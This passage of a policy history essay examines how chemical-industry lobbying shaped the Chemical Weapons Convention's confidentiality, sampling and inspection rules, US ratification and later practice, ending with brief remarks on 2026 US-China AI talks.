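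A lack of complaints is also weaker evidence than a lack of leaks, because a company can complain only if it discovers the theft and connects it with an inspection. The Rohm and Haas case shows how long it can take to trace even a known theft. Still, if inspectors had been stealing regularly, decades without a complaint would be surprising, since the industry had been watching for theft from the beginning.

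### The OPCW's first five years

The OPCW carried out more than 1,200 inspections in about 50 countries between 1997 and 2002. Much as the manufacturers had feared, its inspectors came from 68 countries, and most were professional chemical engineers or industrial chemists who could understand what they saw. But they were full-time employees of the organisation, which gave them less reason to serve an outside company than temporary staff would have had.

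The figure of 1,200 overstates how much of the chemical industry inspectors saw. More than 65 percent of their resources went to watching states destroy their chemical weapons. Factory inspections were limited to 24 hours at Schedule 3 plants and plants making other organic chemicals, and to 96 hours at Schedule 2 plants. Inspectors had much less time than the engineer at Luling under the 24-hour limit, but more under the 96-hour limit.

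Member states classified most of the data they sent to the OPCW as highly confidential, according to Manley, who worked there. The organisation had no approved secure computer system until late 2000, so for more than three years its staff handled all of it on paper. That must have made the data harder to steal in bulk, but it also made the declarations harder to analyse.

Manley's review lists the problems the organisation still had to solve, including unclear declaration rules, an outdated list of equipment and the difficulty of taking samples. It does not discuss leaks, but this is weak evidence that none had occurred, because it is a short review of verification by an insider.

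The review is more informative about sampling. Negotiators had expected inspectors to take samples regularly at chemical plants, but inspectors rarely did. Their main approved instrument combined a gas chromatograph, which separates a mixture into its components, with a mass spectrometer, which identifies them. With its supporting equipment it weighed 300 to 500 kilograms, and teams usually travelled on scheduled passenger flights. Manley thought they would have brought it despite its weight if companies had not objected so strongly. Many companies feared what a full analysis would reveal and wanted sampling only as a last resort, to resolve an anomaly that an inspection had already found.

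No state had requested a challenge inspection either. The OPCW's first five years are therefore a fair test of short visits in which inspectors looked around and checked records. They provide much less evidence about whether trade secrets would be safe when inspectors sampled a production line, because companies had largely avoided such sampling.

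## What the industry obtained in the treaty text, and what it did not

Companies could resist sampling after 1997 partly because the treaty gave their governments grounds to resist it. At most commercial plants, inspectors need the host government's agreement before they can send a sample to an outside laboratory. The manufacturers got most of what they wanted for plants that make Schedule 3 or unlisted chemicals. They got less for Schedule 2 plants, and nothing for companies that lose money through a leak of confidential information.

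| What the associations wanted | What the treaty provides | Evidence that lobbying caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Production figures in broad ranges | Ranges for Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals, exact totals for Schedule 2 | Weak: the known record of the request dates from after the text |
| Facility agreements | Standard at Schedule 2 plants, elsewhere only if the host government asks | Moderate: both associations favoured them when Sweden wanted to drop them |
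| Limits on access to records | The host can refuse at Schedule 3 and other plants, but not in general at Schedule 2 plants | Weak: same problem of dates |
| Samples analysed on site, and only for listed chemicals | Mostly granted | Fairly strong: a congressional study says the industry asked for it |
| Extra inspections that look only for Schedule 1 chemicals | The "particular aim" at Schedule 3 and other plants | Moderate: close to a CEFIC paper, but some governments also wanted narrow inspections |
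| Random choice of plants | Weighted random choice at Schedule 3 and other plants | Weak: West Germany had proposed it |
| Routine inspection of many more plants | Partly granted | Fairly strong, though Sweden had a similar plan |
| A right to reject inspectors | Governments have it, with time limits | Weak: nuclear inspections already worked this way |
| Secrecy rules inside the OPCW | The Confidentiality Annex | Moderate: governments had their own secrets to protect |
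| Payment for losses from a leak | Nothing | No gain |

The Office of Technology Assessment made the broadest claim for the industry's influence. It wrote that the manufacturers' forum in Geneva had led to "a number of treaty provisions" that limited intrusive inspection and protected company secrets, and that industry experts had helped shape the procedures for commercial plants. But it recorded several of the industry's demands only in 1993, after the negotiators had finished. One was the CMA's demand for broad ranges, which the association supported with an SRI study published in July 1992, less than two months before the Conference on Disarmament sent off the final text. The CMA may well have asked for ranges earlier, but the study came too late to explain why the treaty has them.

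In the Conference on Disarmament's explanatory note of June 1992, the chairman of the talks said that the industry rules built on work by an Australian official and a Swedish ambassador, a paper from twelve delegations, and "many private consultations". No industry association appears in the note. This is weak evidence against lobbying, because a chairman would naturally credit delegations, and a company's idea could enter the draft only through one of them. According to the note, inspections would focus on individual plants, not whole sites, to meet "concerns about undue interference in industrial activities", but it does not identify who had raised those concerns.

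### Production figures

Schedule 3 producers report their output as one of five ranges, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VIII*. The lowest is 30 to 200 tonnes and the highest is anything above 100,000. A plant in the 1,000 to 10,000 range could be making ten times as much as another in the same range, so a competitor learns very little from the range. Plants that make unlisted chemicals reveal even less, because they report a single rough total for all such compounds and do not have to name them.

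Schedule 2 plants must declare exact totals, so the dye-ingredient plant imagined earlier would have to report that it consumed 500 tons of thiodiglycol, not "400 to 600". The first declaration covers three years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the treaty rules, *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VII*. Each declared plant also states its production capacity, and the site reports when in the coming year it expects to make or use the chemical.

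The treaty limits who sees these totals, though not very clearly. Any member state can ask for a list of declared plant sites with their owners, locations, activities and chemicals, but not their tonnages or capacity. However, the Confidentiality Annex entitles members to receive one another's declarations routinely, "in accordance with" the inspection rules, so a cautious company would have to assume that foreign officials might see its figures.

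An exemption for companies that only buy Schedule 3 chemicals probably helped small firms more than the ranges did. A firm that uses phosgene but does not make it has nothing to declare under the Schedule 3 rules. The chairman presented this exemption as part of a bargain over which chemicals should go on which list and did not connect it with the manufacturers.

### Limits on routine inspections

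The thresholds and notice periods in the treaty match those the Office of Technology Assessment had reported. The other limits depend heavily on the class of chemical. The rules for unlisted chemicals are in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part IX*.

| | Schedule 2 plants | Schedule 3 plants | Other organic chemical plants |
|---|---|---|---|
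| Longest inspection, unless the host agrees to extend it | 96 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Most inspections per site | Two a year | Two a year | Two a year |
| Yearly cap for the whole country | None | Three plus 5 percent of declared sites, up to 20 | Shares the Schedule 3 cap |
| Facility agreement | Yes, unless the host government and the OPCW agree to do without | Only if the host government requests one | Only if the host government requests one |
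| Managed access inside the declared plant | No specific right | No specific right | Yes |
| Access to the rest of the site | Under the facility agreement, or managed access if there is none | By agreement | By agreement |
| Access to records | "As appropriate", to check for diversion and false declarations | By agreement | By agreement |
| Analysis at an outside laboratory | If the inspectors think it necessary | Only with the host government's agreement | Only with the host government's agreement |

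The national cap is probably the most valuable of these limits for companies in large countries. A country reaches the maximum of 20 inspections a year when it has 340 declared sites, and declaring more sites does not raise that number. A country with 5,000 declared sites would therefore receive at most 20 inspections a year, or an average of one per site every 250 years. A country with 20 sites can receive four a year, or one per site every five years, so a plant there is 50 times as likely to be inspected.

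The cap also weakens deterrence. A government making nerve agent at one of the 5,000 sites would have about a 4 percent chance of being inspected there over ten years, if all sites were equally likely to be chosen. The real odds vary because the OPCW weights its random selection by geography and by what it knows about each site. The associations had offered to accept inspections at many more plants. The final text covered more plants, but allowed so few inspections that most manufacturers in large countries would never have one.

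The US government was partly responsible for that outcome. It at first favoured the associations' offer, but then became worried about sensitive military sites that made or stored treaty-controlled chemicals, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, and narrowed the range of plants open to routine inspection. The chairman described the cap only as a compromise, so its origin is uncertain. Inspections of plants making unlisted chemicals would also not start until the fourth year after the treaty took effect, unless the members decided otherwise.

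CEFIC came close to getting ad hoc inspections limited to Schedule 1 chemicals, although most Western governments had opposed this. Under the treaty, the particular aim of inspections at both Schedule 3 plants and plants making unlisted chemicals is to verify that no Schedule 1 chemicals are present. Inspectors also check that the plant's activities match its declaration, and they may sample for any undeclared chemical on the treaty's three schedules. The resemblance between CEFIC's position and the treaty text is good circumstantial evidence of influence. But developing countries and, later, the United States also wanted less intrusive inspections, and pressure from either might have produced the same wording.

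### Samples and records

The treaty's sampling rules are the best evidence that the industry's lobbying worked. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote that negotiators built special protections into the treaty "at industry's request", and gave as its example the right to ask for on-site analysis that tests only for treaty-controlled chemicals.

That description slightly overstates what the companies obtained. The general rules, in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part II*, call for samples to be analysed on site "where possible". Otherwise, inspectors can send them to designated laboratories, at least two of which must analyse them. Inspectors need the host's agreement to do this only at Schedule 3 plants and plants making unlisted chemicals. The host has some control at every plant, because its representatives or the plant's staff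 normally take the samples while inspectors watch, and it can keep a duplicate of each one.

The limit on what inspectors test for is firmer. In all three classes, the stated purpose of routine sampling is to look for undeclared scheduled chemicals. This protected companies from broad chemical analysis, but it left a gap for unlisted agents. Members added novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1 through changes that took effect in June 2020, according to the OPCW's text of the treaty. In the treaty's first 23 years, inspectors running a routine test confined to the schedules would not have reported them.

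The treaty lets the host government negotiate access to records, but does not explicitly exempt yields, catalysts or customer lists. The general rules allow inspectors to examine any documents they consider relevant, but the special rules for each class of plant take precedence. At a Schedule 3 plant, inspectors see records only if they and the host government agree that this would help.

This weakened verification because, under the final text, the host government could refuse the kind of random check of plant records that settled a dispute in the British trial of 1991. Inspectors would still report any question they could not resolve, so a refusal might draw unwelcome attention. The manufacturers wanted this protection, but the surviving statement of their demand, by the CMA lawyer Michael Walls, is in the study published in 1993.

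### The Confidentiality Annex

By 22 June 1992, the Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992) included a separate confidentiality annex of about six pages, as France had proposed in 1989. Four days later, the chairman listed the annex among the parts that delegations had agreed on, at least tentatively. They were still arguing about inspections of plants that make unlisted chemicals. The annex is as binding as the treaty's main articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis*.

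The main rules are in the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*. The OPCW may ask for only the minimum information it needs. Information is confidential if the state that supplied it, and that it concerns, marks it confidential. The Director-General can also treat information as confidential if its release could reasonably be expected to harm the state it concerns or the working of the treaty.

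A government does not have to justify marking information as confidential. The CMA wanted companies to have much the same freedom under American freedom-of-information law, where agencies and courts could reject a claim of secrecy. In The Hague, no court would reject the marking, but the government, not the company, decided whether to apply it.

OPCW staff may see confidential information only if they need it for their work. Each post has a written job description that specifies what its holder may see. The OPCW must notify a government at least 30 days before clearing an employee to see that country's confidential information. Staff must also store information in a form that does not directly identify the plant it came from, as far as verification allows. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this last measure might be the most effective, because a process temperature is much less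 useful to a competitor who cannot tell whose process it is.

The treaty allows photographs and plans that inspectors need only for one plant to stay locked up at that plant. The second American trial inspection had tested this arrangement and may have influenced the text, but negotiators could have thought of such an obvious precaution themselves.

Inspectors may not record information that they come across by chance and that is unrelated to the treaty. This rule helps keep such information from building up in files in The Hague, but inspectors can still remember what they saw. Someone in the position of the Monsanto engineer at Luling could obey the rule and still go home knowing how the process worked.

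Every staff member signs a secrecy agreement that lasts until five years after they leave. A separate duty not to disclose confidential information has no end date. Neither stops former inspectors from joining a chemical company immediately, though some analysts had wanted to bar them from doing so for five years.

The annex left the levels of classification for later. It required the OPCW to create a system with clear criteria, taking account of work done during the talks. The OPCW set out that system in its confidentiality policy in May 1997, a month after the treaty took effect (OPCW 1997). Under the policy, the sensitivity of information depends partly on the damage its release could do, explicitly including damage to a commercial firm, and partly on the advantage it could give someone else (OPCW, *Confidentiality Supplement*, 2008).

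### French text, industry idea?

The Office of Technology Assessment wrote that the treaty contains the annex "in response to suggestions from the world chemical industry". Its footnote cites only the pages of the draft treaty where the annex appears, and those pages cannot show where the idea came from.

The claim could still be true even though France wrote the paper. Only a government could put a text before the Conference, so an industry proposal would have needed a sponsor. Manufacturers had also raised the subject before France submitted its paper.

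Governments also had many reasons of their own to want confidentiality rules. The confidentiality annex begins by applying its protections to "both civil and military activities and facilities". Argentina, Brazil and India had also pressed the subject, and the early agreement on the annex suggests that few delegations needed much persuading. The treaty would probably have had confidentiality rules without industry lobbying. Manufacturers more likely affected how early the subject came up and how detailed the rules were.

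### Rights for governments, not for companies

The treaty gives companies very few rights of their own. The host government negotiates the facility agreement, can object to an inspector, and decides whether a sample can leave the country. Plant staff may brief the inspectors, take samples and photographs, and answer questions, but these are mostly tasks rather than powers.

The treaty gives rights to governments rather than companies, which matters if their interests differ. A government that wants to clear itself of suspicion may prefer to show inspectors everything, and the treaty gives the company no way to stop it. A state-owned producer is in a better position because its owner holds the rights. Governments could give private companies a say through their own laws, but each would have to choose to do so.

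The rules for rejecting inspectors balance this protection against delay. A government can refuse a proposed inspector without giving a reason, within 30 days of acknowledging the list of names. It can also object later, but the objection takes another 30 days to take effect. Once it has notice of an inspection, it cannot remove anyone from the team, so a company that recognised a competitor's former chemist on the list the day before a visit would have to let that person in.

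Companies are in their weakest position after a leak. If a government alleges a breach of confidentiality, the Director-General must promptly investigate. The Director-General must punish staff who broke the rules, and in serious cases may lift their immunity from prosecution. Under the general inspection rules, the Director-General should lift an inspector's immunity only if keeping it would obstruct justice and lifting it would not harm the treaty's work.

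The Office of Technology Assessment doubted that this power would achieve much, because it would matter only if the inspector was held by a government able and willing to prosecute. The treaty could have required every member state to either prosecute or extradite a guilty inspector, but a cheating government could then have threatened honest inspectors with false charges of espionage. The negotiators left the decision to the Director-General, which protected inspectors better than it protected companies.

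A special commission appointed by the member states handles disputes about a breach that involves both a member state and the OPCW. According to the OPCW, a preparatory body drafted the confidentiality policy that contains the commission's rules and set up the classification system. The annex gives companies no right to bring a case before the commission and does not mention compensation.

The treaty states that the OPCW "shall not be held liable" for a breach by its staff. The American manufacturers had asked their own government for a claims process, so negotiators in Geneva had not considered and rejected their request.

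### Challenge inspections: delay but no refusal

None of these protections lets a state refuse a challenge inspection. Article IX of the treaty, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site), requires each member to permit one at any location it controls. The Executive Council can stop a request only if three-quarters of all its members vote against it within 12 hours because they consider it frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The state requesting the inspection and the state to be inspected do not take part in the decision.

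Delegations had disagreed widely about how long a host should have to prepare. Some would allow only a few hours, while others wanted 72 or 144, and there was even talk of six months. The compromise is in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part X*. Counting from the team's arrival in the country, it works like this:

1. At least 12 hours before arrival, the host learns which site the team will inspect.
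2. Within 12 hours of arrival, the host begins to record vehicles leaving the site.
3. Within 24 hours, the host accepts the requested boundary or proposes another.
4. Within 36 hours, the host brings the team to the boundary.
5. Within 108 hours, the host lets the team inside the requested boundary.
6. The inspection can last up to 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees.

A host that uses all the time available therefore has about 120 hours, or five days, between learning the location and letting anyone in. Inspectors can check vehicles that leave during the negotiations at the site, subject to managed access. They cannot search people or their private cars on the way out, so a company could send papers home with its staff, either to protect its most sensitive information or to hide false records.

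Factories that make declared Schedule 2 or 3 chemicals get much less time. If the requested boundary falls within the one already declared, the host must bring the team there within 24 hours and may delay entry with a briefing of at most three hours. The long timetable mainly helps undeclared sites, including secret military ones, which supports the view that governments, not manufacturers, were responsible for the delay.

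The final text also removed the most damaging part of the four governments' 1991 paper, the host's power to block any boundary it disliked. Under the treaty, the host can propose a different boundary only if it contains all of the requested one. If the two sides still disagree after 72 hours at the site, the host's boundary becomes final. The host can therefore gain time, but it cannot keep the suspected building out of the inspection.

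Once inside, the team negotiates with the host over what inspectors can see. The host must allow "the greatest degree of access", taking into account any constitutional limits on searches and any protection for property. The host can cover equipment and limit inspectors to a sample of buildings, as in the British trials. It can also restrict chemical tests to checking whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present, which is close to what the manufacturers wanted at their own plants.

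In return, the host must make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it withheld is unrelated to the suspected violation, though it may not succeed. The inspectors then report how much access and cooperation they received, and the Executive Council considers whether there was a violation. The host can ask the OPCW to keep unrelated secrets out of the version of the report that other governments see, but the OPCW has the final say. A company could therefore hide a proprietary reactor from a challenge inspection if its government found another way to persuade the inspectors that nobody was using the reactor to make nerve agent.

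## Did the protections go too far, or not far enough?

American opponents of the treaty said its confidentiality rules did too little to protect trade secrets and constitutional rights. Verification specialists thought the rules, and the exceptions governments later added, would make cheating easier.

### The Senate hearing of April 1997

The United States signed the treaty in January 1993 but took more than four years to ratify it. In September 1996, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Senate Executive Report 104-33* recommended approval, with 7 conditions and 11 declarations. Supporters then postponed the vote because they were not sure of winning it, according to *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 2003 Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress. The treaty was due to take effect on 29 April 1997, whether or not the United States had ratified it.

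Two weeks before that date, the committee's chairman, Jesse Helms, held a hearing on how the treaty would affect American business. Helms opposed the treaty and wanted to show that the CMA did not speak for most of the companies affected. In the hearing transcript, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, 1997), he says the CMA represented 191 companies, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 businesses and perhaps 8,000. He also quoted Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, who had told the committee that big companies' skill in handling regulators was "a barrier to entry" for smaller ones.

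Joseph Biden, the committee's senior Democrat, gave much lower figures. He said about 2,000 companies would have to file reports, and 90 percent of them would fill in only a short form. Fewer than 35 American plants would come under the Schedule 2 rules and about 100 under Schedule 3.

Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, a Texas company with about 200 employees, made the best case for the small firms. Dixie made no scheduled chemicals, but it would have to declare its output of other organic chemicals, and inspectors could then visit. Johnson said that the paperwork would not be "unduly burdensome", but that an inspector who watched a reactor would learn its temperature, pressure, catalyst and reaction time, and the company's know-how would be "gone forever".

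Johnson explained why large companies worried less. An ethylene producer can buy its process from an engineering firm, and it competes through the size and location of its plant. A specialty producer makes small batches by methods it developed itself and does not license. So the CMA's larger members could honestly say that the treaty was safe for them, but this did not show that it was safe for a specialty producer like Dixie.

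Biden called Johnson's concern legitimate but compared the chance of an inspection to that of winning the lottery, which was an exaggeration. The treaty allowed at most 20 inspections a year across roughly 1,900 American sites of this kind, so an average site had about a 1 percent chance each year and a 10 percent chance over ten years. William Reinsch of the Commerce Department promised to negotiate an agreement that would keep inspectors away from whatever Dixie wanted to hide, but he could not guarantee its terms because the OPCW would also have to accept them.

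Other companies had misunderstood the treaty. An executive of Ultramar Diamond Shamrock, an oil refiner, wrote that reporting chemicals such as chlorine, ammonia and sulphuric acid could cost it $500,000 a year. None of these three chemicals is organic or on the treaty's lists, and the executive admitted in the letter that the company did not have "a thorough understanding" of the treaty. Wayne Spears, who owned a plastic pipe-fittings company with 1,100 employees, had put off a large expansion and written more than 10,000 letters against ratification.

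Biden said that Spears would not be inspected at all. He was right about routine inspections, but Spears's written statement was mainly about challenge inspections, which can take place at any site. A challenge inspection of a maker of pipe fittings was very unlikely, but the treaty did not rule it out.

Kathleen Bailey of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, described a mock inspection of a chemical plant in which analysts identified the product, some intermediate chemicals and the reducing agents from soil and water collected outside the buildings. They used the same type of instrument that treaty inspectors would bring. Covering equipment inside a plant would not prevent such analysis. The treaty limited what inspectors could test for, but Bailey warned that they could collect material secretly, for example on a handkerchief. Residue could also stay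 in the instrument after cleaning, and buying the exposed parts to prevent later analysis would cost about $15,000 per inspection.

Reinsch replied that the Defense Department had developed procedures for escorts to control the instrument. Those procedures covered the official tests but not sampling with a handkerchief. Bailey had shown that someone could steal secrets by taking samples, but not that this would be easier than bribing an employee.

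### The CMA's reply

Fred Webber, the CMA's president, said the association had begun with many of the same concerns and had helped draft the rules to deal with them. Protecting confidential business information had been its "top priority", and Webber thought it had succeeded. The CMA did represent some smaller firms, since about a third of its members had annual sales below $100 million.

Helms quoted Will Carpenter, who had led the industry's work on the treaty, as saying in 1989 that a good treaty would mean "significant losses of information that we consider confidential". Webber answered that negotiators had made much progress since then and that Carpenter now supported the text. This is plausible, since the final rules limited sampling and access to records at most commercial plants. But Webber also told the committee that inspectors would face personal liability for leaks, and did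 not mention that they had immunity unless the OPCW's Director-General waived it.

The CMA was not completely united. The president of Sterling Chemicals wrote to Helms that giving foreign inspectors "almost unlimited access" was unacceptable and that preparing for one visit would cost at least $200,000. Another Sterling executive had just signed the CMA board's letter endorsing the treaty.

The industry also had a commercial reason to want ratification by 1997. Members of the treaty would have to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members after three years. Webber first estimated that this put $600 million of American exports at risk each year, then gave $500 million to $600 million for imports and exports combined. *Important Questions Remain* (Republican Policy Committee, 1997) put the CMA's highest estimate for exports at $227 million, or about 0.38 percent of the industry's total.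 Lost trade was therefore probably a useful argument for the CMA but not its main reason for supporting a treaty it had backed since the 1970s.

The Senate approved ratification on 24 April by 74 votes to 26, seven more than the two-thirds it needed. If eight supporters had changed sides, the treaty would have failed. Nobody can say how many votes the CMA's support won, but opposition from the main industry affected could easily have turned eight senators against the treaty.

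### What Congress added

The critics lost the vote but got much of what they demanded. The U.S. Senate (1997) attached 28 conditions to its approval, several of which protected companies.

One condition dealt with leaks. If an OPCW employee deliberately disclosed an American company's secrets and caused a loss, the president had to notify Congress. The Director-General then had 270 days to waive the employee's immunity. Otherwise, the United States would withhold half of its yearly contribution until the immunity was waived or the matter was settled to the company's satisfaction. This gave American companies a kind of leverage over the OPCW that the treaty did not give any company.

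The 1998 US law implementing the treaty went further and let companies seek compensation from the government for secrets lost through OPCW employees, as the Congressional Research Service explains. Manufacturers had wanted a similar claims process. Critics thought the law demanded too little proof and would encourage unfounded claims. The law also exempted confidential business information from release under the Freedom of Information Act, with some exceptions.

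The limits on inspection are in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*. Some conflict with the treaty more than others.

| American rule | Relation to the treaty |
|---|---|
| The president may refuse any inspection that "may pose a threat" to national security | Conflicts with it: the treaty gives no right to refuse |
| No sample may go to a laboratory outside the United States | Conflicts with it where inspectors have the right to send samples away, as at Schedule 2 plants |
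| If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant | Partly compatible: the treaty allows for constitutional limits on searches |
| No reports or routine inspections for mixtures with less than 80 percent of a Schedule 3 chemical | The treaty left the figure to its members, who had informally agreed on 30 percent |
| Inspectors may not see pricing, marketing, personnel or research data | Mostly compatible: the rule gives way if the treaty requires access |
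| An FBI agent accompanies the inspectors, but no environmental or workplace-safety officials do | Compatible: the treaty does not dictate which officials act as escorts |

The last rule addressed a warning in Sterling's letter that environmental and safety officials might use the visit to look for violations of their own rules. The law also offered companies help from the Defense Department in preparing for inspections, free for small businesses and for many producers of Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals.

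The warrant rule could seriously obstruct challenge inspections. To get a criminal warrant, the government must show a judge probable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. Bailey had pointed out that a state requesting a challenge inspection did not have to supply evidence that strong, and did not have to name the exact site until 12 hours before the inspectors arrived. If the owner refused entry and the evidence was weak, an American judge might have to keep the inspectors out. The law requires the government to pass on the requesting state's evidence, but that state might not want to show its intelligence to an American court.

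The concentration rule could exempt large amounts of material. A plant that makes 1,000 tons a year of a 50 percent solution of a Schedule 3 chemical produces 500 tons of the chemical itself, far above the 200-ton threshold for routine inspection. The plant would have to declare it under the 30 percent standard but not under the American one.

The power to refuse an inspection is the hardest of these rules to defend, because managed access already protects unrelated secrets and the OPCW's Executive Council can reject an abusive request. The U.S. president can refuse an inspection without showing that managed access would fail to protect such secrets or that the request is abusive.

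### The example set for other countries

Amy Smithson argued in *Still Rudderless*, a 1999 review of the treaty's first two years, that the United States was doing more than any other member to weaken it. The United States had not yet declared its commercial chemical plants, so the OPCW could not carry out routine inspections of them. Italy, China, France and Germany had threatened to stop inspections on their own territory until it did.

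Smithson relied partly on interviews with people who asked for anonymity, so many of the incidents she describes are hard to check. In one, inspectors had brought the wrong electrical adapter, and their American escorts would not lend them one or let them buy one nearby. American officials also would not let inspectors weigh large containers of chemical agent. They cited safety, but privately admitted that some containers held less than the United States had declared. India later resisted weighing too, and Russia and South Korea repeated American arguments for limiting the tagging and sampling of munitions.

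These disputes were about military stockpiles, so they are weak evidence of whether commercial confidentiality had gone too far. The ban on sending samples abroad is more relevant, because Congress meant it partly to protect companies. Two other countries had already told the OPCW's head that they would copy it. A government hiding a nerve-agent plant could then insist on testing samples in a domestic laboratory and cite American law as precedent.

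Germany, France and Japan pressed for a rule requiring inspectors to hand over their notebooks for copying at the end of a visit. The OPCW's lawyers advised that the treaty made the notebooks inviolable, but the member states adopted the rule anyway. By 1999 almost every host was asking for copies. Copying lets a company see whether inspectors have written down a secret, but inspectors can still remember it. It also discourages them from recording doubts about a host that can bar them from future visits. The verification specialists had the better argument on this point, because the rule gave companies little protection and probably made inspectors more cautious.

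Smithson did not blame the American chemical industry. By this account the CMA never asked for the president's power of refusal, the ban on exporting samples or the 80 percent threshold, and industry representatives had informally accepted 30 percent. That fits the CMA's 1997 statement to the Senate that it could accept the treaty as written. But companies outside the CMA may have wanted more. The law also exempted chemicals that escape as by-products in waste, a provision that the Congressional Research Service says was meant particularly to help paper manufacturers.

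The American exceptions therefore came mostly from senators and others who distrusted the treaty.

### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

As of July 2025, no member state had ever requested a challenge inspection, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Nor had any requested a formal investigation of alleged use. The president's power to refuse a challenge inspection has therefore never been tested.

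One possible explanation is that challenge inspections deter violations, as George Bush had intended. But deterrence cannot be the full explanation, because OPCW investigators concluded in 2020 that Syria's air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017, more than three years after Syria joined the treaty. The United States has also publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty.

American law even seems to require a request in such cases. Under one of the U.S. Senate's conditions, a president with persuasive information of a violation that threatens national security must urgently seek a challenge inspection. Presidents have some room to avoid this because they decide whether the condition applies. Clinton also accepted the conditions "without prejudice" to the president's constitutional authority over diplomacy (Clinton, 1997, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*).

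The OPCW gives a more practical explanation, which is that governments have preferred special missions. Over the past decade it has carried these out in Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and Britain. A country where someone has used a nerve agent can invite experts to confirm what the substance was without formally accusing another state. This is quicker and less confrontational than a challenge inspection, but it cannot replace one, because experts invited to Britain to identify a poison cannot enter a suspected factory in Russia.

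Requesting a challenge inspection carries considerable political risks. The accuser may have to reveal intelligence, and the delay of up to five days at undeclared sites gives the accused time to hide evidence. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused government can cite the result as proof of innocence. It may also demand an inspection in return. An American president would have another reason to hesitate, because refusing the return inspection would be embarrassing and accepting it might expose military secrets.

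The OPCW cannot solve this alone. In October 2025, its Director-General reminded member states that the secretariat "cannot initiate any investigation" (OPCW, 2025).

Practical obstacles matter less, though they could delay a requested inspection. By May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not designated a point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had not told the OPCW which radio frequencies its teams could use. Inspectors can normally serve for only seven years, which makes it hard to keep experienced staff. The limit also sends more former inspectors back into the job market, which manufacturers had worried about. Since November 2024 the OPCW has been able to rehire some former inspectors.

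Money is now a more urgent problem. Deutsch (2026) reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual €83 million budget in November 2026, largely because the United States had not paid its dues. The agency said it might have to pause work on destroying banned munitions in Syria. A shortfall of that size could limit verification more than any rule about trade secrets.

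Confidentiality is probably only a small part of why governments have not used challenge inspections. The treaty's protections for companies do not stop a government from requesting one, and the most likely targets would be military or secret state sites. The American exceptions may have contributed by giving a suspected state an excuse to refuse, but accusing another government would have been difficult even without them.

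The International Council of Chemical Associations, which speaks for national associations including the CMA's successor, has mostly urged the OPCW's members to bring in the remaining countries and apply the rules evenly. Large manufacturers had the same aim in 1991. Further secrecy has not been the industry's main public demand.

### The biological weapons protocol

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons but has no inspection system. In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol to add one, using the chemical treaty as a partial model. The protocol would have required declarations from certain laboratories and production plants, random visits to check them, and investigations of suspected violations.

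American drug and biotechnology companies accepted investigations where there was good evidence of a violation, but they strongly opposed routine or random visits. A biotechnology company's most valuable secret may be a living organism, rather than the operating conditions a chemical producer wants to protect, and someone who stole a few cells could grow more. The companies also feared that a visit would start rumours that they were making weapons.

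They also doubted that visits would catch anyone. A fermenter that makes a vaccine can also grow anthrax, and a plant can quickly destroy the evidence by sterilising its equipment. This objection was stronger than it would have been for most chemical plants, because a government needs tons of nerve agent for a large arsenal but can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from a tiny sample.

By the spring of 2001 the chairman of the talks, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a compromise text. It let the visited government decide how much access to give during a random visit, which addressed much of the companies' concern about secrets. The United States rejected it that July. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the protocol would not improve verification and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The American government also feared that the text would weaken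 export controls, which several developing countries wanted to loosen.

Biodefence was probably a more important reason than commercial secrecy. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built a small germ production plant from commercial equipment and tested a model of a Soviet-style germ bomb. The government described this as defensive research, but inspectors might have asked awkward questions about it. The access rules in Tóth's text could have protected most company secrets, but they would have been less useful to a government that did not want to declare the projects at all.

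Britain and Germany also had large drug industries with similar reasons to protect their secrets, but both were willing to keep working from the chairman's text, so commercial secrecy alone does not explain the American decision. The administration of George W. Bush was also sceptical of the whole approach, and at a conference that December it tried to end the negotiating group's mandate.

The drug companies' opposition still mattered because it left the biological protocol without a strong business ally in Washington. The CMA had campaigned for the chemical treaty, which passed the Senate with seven votes to spare. A president could reject the biological protocol without upsetting the industry it would have regulated.

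## What frontier AI developers say about disclosure and inspection

As of early December 2026, no governments were publicly negotiating an AI treaty that would send inspectors into companies. The nearest thing was a dialogue between the United States and China, which Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to start by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

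The US-China agenda was modest, with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expecting the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that November, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

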